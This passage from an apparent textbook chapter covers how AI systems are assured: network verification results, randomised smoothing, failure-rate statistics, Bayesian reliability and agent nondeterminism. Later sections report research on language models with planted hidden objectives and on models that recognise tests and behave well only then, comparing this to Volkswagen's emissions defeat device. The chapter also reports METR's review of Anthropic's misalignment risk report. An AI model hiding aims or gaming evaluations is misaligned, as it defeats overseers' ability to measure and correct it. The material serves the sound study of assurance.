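| f(x) | −1 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |

Over the whole range, the bounds on f(x) are −1 and 1.5. This is inconclusive because interval bounds don't account for both units receiving the same x. An output of −1 would require the first unit to produce 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second to produce 0.5, which happens only at x = 1.5.

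Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit becomes active, solves the problem. The lower bound is 0 on both parts, so f is non-negative everywhere from 0 to 1.5. If the range went up to 3, the verifier could return x = 3 as a counterexample. With enough splitting, a verifier for networks like this one always finds a proof or a counterexample.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Between x = 0 and x = 1.5, the second unit's output never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends, which is x/3. The first unit's output is simply x. It follows that

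f(x) ≥ x − 2·(x/3) = x/3

which is never negative. The leading verifiers calculate linear bounds like this one for whole networks and split only when the bounds are too loose.

A photograph has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on the network's units instead, treating each undecided unit as inactive in one case and active in the other. Each split can double the number of cases, so ten undecided units can give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and 50 can give about 10¹⁵. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but probably not for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of problems whose networks encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A method that could verify every network quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly,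 but no known method solves 3-SAT in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues made an early breakthrough with *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units and split on them only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so splitting on all of them would give about 10⁹⁰ cases. One of their proofs showed that the networks they checked never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found a rule that one network violated. Some of these results took many hours of computing.

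In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the same networks, within time limits that averaged under two minutes per question. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

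| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |

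Apart from those about ACAS Xu, these questions are about whether small pixel changes can alter a classification. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their designers had already removed the images that a simple method could verify. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Large language models are also transformers, and many have thousands of times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

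The percentages of questions settled also depend on how people chose the questions, so they do not measure how robust the networks are. Certified accuracy is a better measure. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, which attacks cannot do.

One contribution to the competition gives this figure for two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, each tested on 10,000 images with changes of up to 2/255 per value. The first has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of images, so its worst-case accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The second, a wider network, has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%, so its worst-case accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because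 these ranges overlap, we can't tell which classifier is more robust, even after up to 1,000 seconds of computing per image.

Making a network's robustness provable also lowers its accuracy, because developers usually have to train the network specially to keep its bounds tight. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, one network trained this way classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35%. The classifier by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 94% on unaltered images and 74% under attack, but without a proof. A developer who expects mostly ordinary images and only occasional attacks would probably prefer this classifier, despite the risk that a stronger attack will lower the 74%.

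### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are conventional programs and can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one leading verifier, 58 from another and one from α,β-CROWN. The 3-SAT problems help expose such errors because their answers are known in advance, which gives testers an oracle. The transformer problems have no such oracle, and one verifier reported proofs for all 200 of them, while the next best reported 123. The designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect, and some of the 200 proofs may be wrong.

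Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. Different software may also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An output very close to the boundary between two classes can therefore be on one side in the proof and on the other in use. The competition's organisers rerun every reported counterexample in one fixed version of the software, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove the discrepancy.

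The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq does for code. This would also make it safer to use verifiers written by AI. Claude largely wrote Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach avoids analysing the network's units, so it works for much larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for a classifier that takes a vote. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning answer with probability p, which is above one half. No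 change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the outcome of the vote. Here, R is a straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand for a network with a flat boundary between two classes. If an image is at distance R from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(R/σ). Moving the image to the boundary reduces that probability to one half, which ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other network with the same p can lose its majority after a smaller move.

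On a photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012 (3/255). The 8/255 attack described earlier can move an image by up to 1.74, so this guarantee does not rule out that attack.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody knows p exactly. Developers estimate it by running the network on noisy copies of the input, then use a cautious lower estimate in the formula. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, they can state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises only to 1.90.

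The 99.9% is the confidence in the lower estimate of p, not the share of attacks that fail. If that estimate is right, no change within the radius alters the majority answer, however clever the attacker. There is a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample made the estimate too high, in which case the stated radius may be wrong.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a system in use has to run the vote on every image. At ten images a second and 1,000 copies per image, a braking system like SMIRK would have to run its detector 10,000 times a second. Fewer copies would take less computation, but the vote would more often return the wrong winner or no clear winner. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details that the network uses to classify the image.

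### Properties that nobody can write down

Suppose a verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range can't alter a detector's output on any of 1,000 photographs. The proof's main limitation is that it doesn't show the detector recognises pedestrians. It does not cover the next photograph, or even the same pedestrian one step to the left, since that step changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. Checking whether the detector was right about the original photographs still requires labels. A stronger proof would show that the detector finds a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values, and such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

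Defenders of network verification can reply that local robustness is still worth proving because the proof rules out a class of attacks that testing cannot. Engineers can also write better properties when the inputs are physical quantities. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so a rule about an approaching aircraft covers real situations and not just small changes to recorded ones. This approach works for many controllers, but it does not help with systems that take camera images as input.

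Some of the competition's problems are meant to bring cameras closer to this ideal. One set concerns camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Verifiers settled 99 of its 100 questions, but the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set joins two networks. The first draws a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers check whether the estimate stays close to the given distance. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 questions, proving this property in eight and refuting it in 12. The property is about the world, but the proofs cover only images that the first network can draw. Testing is needed to find out whether those images represent real roads well enough.

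Agents have a similar problem. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes writing rules about the sequence of actions an agent takes, such as requiring it to authenticate a customer before retrieving an order. A conventional program can check this rule while the agent runs. But a rule for a cooking agent might depend on whether food is "rotten", and the only available check may be another fallible model. Rules can also be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a reply, which satisfies a rule that mentions only reading and replying. Allowing only listed actions would catch the leak, but would also block harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

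### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to whole powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof could give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Unlike testing, it would cover situations the testers did not think of, provided the world model includes them.

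Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative", which fits their view that engineers do not understand learned components well enough to verify them. They wrote this in 2025, before Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries. Those proofs weaken one reason for doubt, that large proofs require so much expert work, but they do not supply a world model or a specification. The library proofs use a model of a processor, which people designed to follow exact rules. Nobody has a comparable description of how pedestrians behave, or a definition of harm that a verifier could use. "Speculative" therefore still seems a fair description of proposals to verify AI systems that act freely in the world.

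The proposals are more realistic where a program can check everything the AI system produces. In the library project, nobody had to prove anything about Claude itself, because Rocq would have rejected an invalid proof from any source. This check resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it works because both the code and the statement to prove are available in exact form.

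## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Developers who can't prove that a system never fails often claim that it rarely fails. This claim makes sense even for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, and some may trigger a fault. The failure probability p is the chance that the next input will trigger one. For a model, p equals 1 − E(h), the chance of a wrong output on an input drawn from the distribution D.

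### From tests without failures to a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, and the system handles all of them correctly. A system with failure probability p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough tests to bring that figure down to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

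The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a software-based primary safety subsystem that had to meet this 1 in 1,000 target.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands, or more often, has at most a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The probability that a system that passed is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before testing, so it may not be 95%.

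A tester can allow for some failures by running more tests.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for p = 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed when failures occur "astronomical", which seems too strong for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000 demands. But the tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Someone who plans for none, sees one, and then extends the run to 4,740 tests has given a bad system two chances to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. With conventional software, engineers usually repair the fault behind a failure and restart the count, because the repaired program is a different one.

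A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

The calculation assumes a perfect oracle, which here means that every label is correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that an average of 3.3% of the labels in popular test sets were wrong. At that rate, a perfect model would appear to fail about 99 of the 2,995 tests, so labels of that quality cannot support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

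### Error bars on a benchmark score

Most published scores for AI models are far from such claims, because the models fail often enough for testers to estimate the rate directly. If a model solves a share s of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 90% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 2.6 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a true rate between about 87.4% and 92.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

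Two models can be compared more precisely if they attempt the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 450 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 440, a difference of two percentage points. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be 3.9 points. When they attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one model solved affect the comparison. If A alone solved 25 and B alone solved 15, the margin falls to 2.5 points, which is still too wide to show that A is better.

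Tasks are often related, which widens the margin. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and a model that understands one project well will probably solve many of its tasks. If the projects were equally large and results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of 2.6 points would grow to about 5.9. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

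None of these margins accounts for faulty tasks. OpenAI counts at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as seriously flawed, an error several times as large as the sampling error.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing not be expected even once in the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights for a modern airliner. With flights averaging 90 minutes, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

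By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure of a billion hours, around 115,000 years, based on a weaker standard. Littlewood and Strigini had shown in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who knows nothing else about a system, and has watched it run for n hours without failing, should give it about even odds of running for another n. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability of no failure in the next m hours is

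n/(n + m)

which is one half when m equals n. Either way, even 1,000 copies running day and night would need more than a century.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid the problem, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One method is to track how the time between failures grows as programmers repair faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli found that these reliability growth models also need far too much testing. Another method is to write two versions of the program separately. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version to that level is feasible because it takes 300,000 hours, or about four months with 100 copies running. But the conclusion depends on independence,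 and checking that joint failures are so rare would take as much testing as checking a single version against the original target. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to assume independence, since failures in their 27 programs coincided far more often than it would predict.

### How inspecting the design closes the gap

Airliner certification relies on evidence beyond test results, and airliners' safety record suggests that it works. Engineers present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a top claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each directly. For the 10-metre braking program, the top claim might be that the car won't hit a stationary obstacle. One supporting claim would be that the car can stop within 10 metres, which a calculation shows is false at 50 km/h. Another would be that the code converts feet to metres correctly, which a proof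 or an inspection can establish. Test results support some of the claims, but most of the support comes from the engineers' understanding of the design.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The assessor starts with a belief that the inspection justifies, for example 95% confidence that the system has no faults that could cause the failure. For the remaining 5%, the assessor does not specify how often the system would fail, so the method assumes whichever possibility gives the worst prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the general solution. The table shows what it implies after n hours without a failure.

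| Belief before testing | Chance of no failure in the next n hours | Chance of no failure in the next 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
| 50% confident of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% confident of no faults | at least 99% | at least 96% |

The worst case for the bottom right-hand cell is a fault that causes a failure about once every 4n hours. Testing for n hours would miss it 78% of the time, and 10n hours of use would expose it 91% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this as a rule: with 95% prior confidence, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more without failure.

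This still falls well short of a billion hours, but a new aircraft doesn't need that much assurance on its first day. If the few aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and ten copies can complete them in six weeks. Each year's flying then supports a prediction for the next year's larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is acceptable in every period as long as the prior confidence was justified.

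The figures in the table depend mostly on that prior confidence. An assessor who is 95% sure that a system has no faults can already predict, with at least 95% probability, that it will never fail. The n hours of testing raise the probability of no failure in the next 10n hours to 96%. If the initial 95% was too optimistic, the testing does little to correct it.

### What could justify prior confidence in a model

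Bloomfield and Rushby think that nothing at present could justify that kind of confidence in a learned component, because its inner workings are too opaque to inspect. More testing can't supply the missing justification. If a developer trusts a detector only because it did well on earlier tests, using that trust as the prior for new tests amounts to running one longer test.

The belief in the table, that the system may well have no faults at all, is also unsuitable for a model. SMIRK's detector, for example, is allowed to miss 7% of nearby pedestrians. A developer could at most be confident that a model's failure probability is below some figure. Salako and Muhammad's method can use this kind of belief, but the resulting predictions cover fewer demands. A model that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 90% chance of handling the next 1,000 without a failure, and almost no chance of handling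 the next 100,000.

Tests that may resemble one another create a less obvious problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* reports that, under some doubts about independence, a long run of successes first raises an assessor's cautious confidence and eventually lowers it. Such a run could mean that the system is excellent, or that the tests are so alike that passing one nearly guarantees passing the rest. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that the effect disappears for a system simple enough to be fault-free, such as a small reactor protection system. A learned detector is not that simple, and a million consecutive frames from one sunny drive might provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests.

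The opposing view is that other evidence about a model deserves some credit. Assessors of conventional software also rely on more than reading code. Salako and Muhammad list successful operation in other environments and the quality of the development process among the evidence that can support a prior. For a model, the equivalent would be the record of earlier models trained in similar ways and what developers know about its training.

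Interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, could provide something closer to an inspection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, but the team that could only talk to the model did not.

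Results like this can be used to estimate how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden aim, and that an audit would detect such an aim three times out of four. A clean audit then reduces the 10% to 2.7%. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model, with a flaw that people had planted. A clean audit would also provide no evidence about ordinary mistakes.

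The other source of evidence for a failure-rate claim is use in the field. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anything important. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This inference is reasonable for common failures but weak for rare ones, and its strength depends on how much the model was used. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents seldom come with exposure data, such as the number of tasks or hours of use, so nobody can turn them into rates.

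The two positions are closer than they seem, because Bloomfield and Rushby treat credit as a matter of degree. They would give little to the model and more to the guards around it. Training records and field data can usefully supplement testing when the target is one failure in 100 or 1,000, but it is hard to see how they could support a claim of one in a billion.

### When tests don't resemble use

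All the calculations so far assume that testers draw their inputs as the world will. To do that they need an operational profile, a description of the kinds of input a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night-time ones, and a tenth of the driving happens at night. Its failure probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

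A tester whose collection contains only 1% night-time images would estimate the failure rate at 0.0015, a quarter of the true figure, even with a million images.

Testers can collect more images of rare conditions and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. In the example, they could take half their images at night, measure the 5% accurately and multiply it by 0.1. This works equally well for conventional programs and learned ones, provided the categories are the ones that matter. Developers can describe the demands on a reactor shutdown system fairly completely, but they can't predict what people will ask a general-purpose language model next year, although they can start from logs of real conversations. The profile also changes as users learn what a system is good at, which is one kind of distribution shift.

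Leaked test questions violate the assumption in another way. If a model has memorised half of the answers in a test of 2,995 questions, only the other half show how it handles new ones, and a perfect score supports a failure probability of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new questions to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while many of the strongest models of the time lost little. Conventional testers face a milder version of the problem, because they can't count a test towards a failure rate if the programmer has already debugged the program against it. This gives them another reason to draw new inputs after a repair.

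### Systems that recognise a test

Fresh questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues studied whether models can recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test might behave just as well either way. But METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 was over this awareness, which METR thought might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests of whether the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour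 that those tests missed.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of them, 2,995 passes contain only about 300 informative results, enough to support a claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the passes provide no evidence for any failure-rate claim, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

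Conventional software has also behaved differently when it detected a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Every car passed in the laboratory and would have kept passing if tested there again. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

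That remedy carries over to models, because developers can compare how a model behaves in real use with how it behaves in tests. The other remedy carries over less well. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception as explicit conditions, which Moritz Contag, Guo Li and colleagues later found in the cars' code (*How They Did It*, 2017). A model may learn to treat tests differently through training, without anybody intending it, and no line of code would show this. Cotra (2026) makes a related complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outsiders find it hard to tell from the alignment scores companies publish whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

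### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the more detailed attempts at an assurance case for AI models. In one part, the report uses a hierarchy of claims to argue that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with aims their developers didn't intend, is unlikely. One of these claims, supported by four lines of evidence, is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and is still unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely".

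| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about unknown severe misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Several weaker conclusions can support a stronger one if they rest on separate evidence. Four lines of evidence that would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time would all miss it less than 1% of the time if their misses were independent, but 30% of the time if the misses came from the same blind spot. Models that recognise tests could create such a blind spot, because a model that does so would look good in its own assessment and its predecessors may have looked good for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise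 tests more often than it believes.

In October, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples withheld from the public version.

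In the terms used above, they accepted the conclusion and rejected much of the prior. This matters because an argument from limited ability weakens with each more capable model, whereas good evidence about training or monitoring might have carried over. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, while an aviation regulator would expect to see much more than the manufacturer's own summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it did neither.

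### Counting driverless miles

People have collected more direct evidence of this kind for self-driving cars than for any other learned system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much would be needed. The US rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety through test driving before putting them on sale.

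The arithmetic still holds, but the fleets have grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.4 deaths over that distance. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have a one in four chance of recording none, so even zero deaths would not have shown that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

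Less severe crashes are more frequent, so their rate can be measured sooner. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious crashes over the 127 million miles. The company did the analysis, and the result depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance or to the choice of comparison. It is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they drive, but much weaker evidence about snowy roads or cities where they have not driven.

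Deaths probably fall along with serious injuries, but that is an inference from one kind of failure to another. A rare fault, such as a software update that disabled the brakes across a fleet, could kill many people without first raising the injury figures.

Being as safe as a human driver may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought the public would not accept driverless cars even if they caused only a tenth as many deaths. To demonstrate a tenth of the human death rate, cars would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, about 22 times Waymo's total in September 2025. The 3/p rule also assumes that the same system drives every mile, but Waymo has changed its software many times while accumulating its total.

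## Repeated runs and new versions

A failure rate describes one version of a system, but developers often replace learned systems with new versions. Some of these systems also give different results on identical requests. A tester who gets a different result therefore has to work out whether the system has changed or whether its results vary between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about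 84% and 16%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which ought to make every run identical.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the output should in theory be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

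The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference is enough to change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that choice.

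The lab found that repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same numbers every time. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors for varying outputs because they finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server is deterministic if it receives the same set of requests, but no user controls what the other users send.

To fix this, the lab rewrote three operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method.

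Even with this remedy, a change of hardware or software version can alter the numbers. Agents also depend on things outside the model, such as a web page that may have changed since yesterday or a tool that may be out of service. The model's provider may also update it without notice, which is one reason Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, argues that an agent never reaches a stable final state. Bhardwaj illustrates the danger with an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced update. The developers learn of the problem from customer complaints.

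To reproduce a failure, developers need a record of whatever varied, including the model version, the random choices and the replies from each tool. Huo and colleagues find that current testing frameworks offer little support for recording and replaying these. A replay also works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If a new version searches for something else, the recording contains no reply to that search.

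### Flaky tests

Conventional software has long had flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code hasn't changed. A test may be flaky because it depends on which of two processes finishes first, or on data that an earlier test left behind. According to research cited by Bhardwaj, flaky failures make up 2 to 16% of all test failures in large software projects.

Programmers often rerun a failed test and accept a pass. This is reasonable if they have good reason to blame the test, for example because it relies on a network connection that occasionally drops. It is a bad habit with agents, because the agent itself may be inconsistent. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but a customer usually gets only the first attempt.

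Bhardwaj argues that testers should accept non-determinism in agents as normal and measure it, whereas conventional testers treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Thinking Machines Lab calls it defeatism to accept unexplained variation just because a model is already probabilistic. Both positions have merit, since they mostly concern different causes of variation. Developers can't prevent variation caused by changes to the web, but they can remove the variation due to batching. Doing so slows responses but makes failures easier to study.

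### The chance that every attempt succeeds

An average success rate hides how failures are spread over tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds on all of k attempts with probability

pᵏ

If an agent has probability p of completing a task in each independent run, the probability that it succeeds in all k runs is pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 8, this is 43%. For a set of tasks, testers calculate pᵏ for each task and average the results. Agents with the same mean success rate can have very different averages on this measure.

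| Success rate on each task | Mean | All 8 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on nine-tenths, 0% on one-tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The right measure depends on the use. One success is enough for a programmer who can check eight proposed repairs and keep one that works, but a company that runs the same refund procedure every day needs every run to succeed. The agent in the last row may suit that company best, because its failures are predictable and the company can have people do the tasks it fails.

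Testers don't know p, the chance that a single run succeeds, so they have to estimate it. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates, on average, the chance that eight runs all succeed. A better estimate is the share of all possible selections of eight of the recorded runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, only 20% of these selections leave out the single failure, so the estimate is 20%, compared with 43% from the eighth power. This estimate is very rough for one task, but the errors tend to average out over many tasks.

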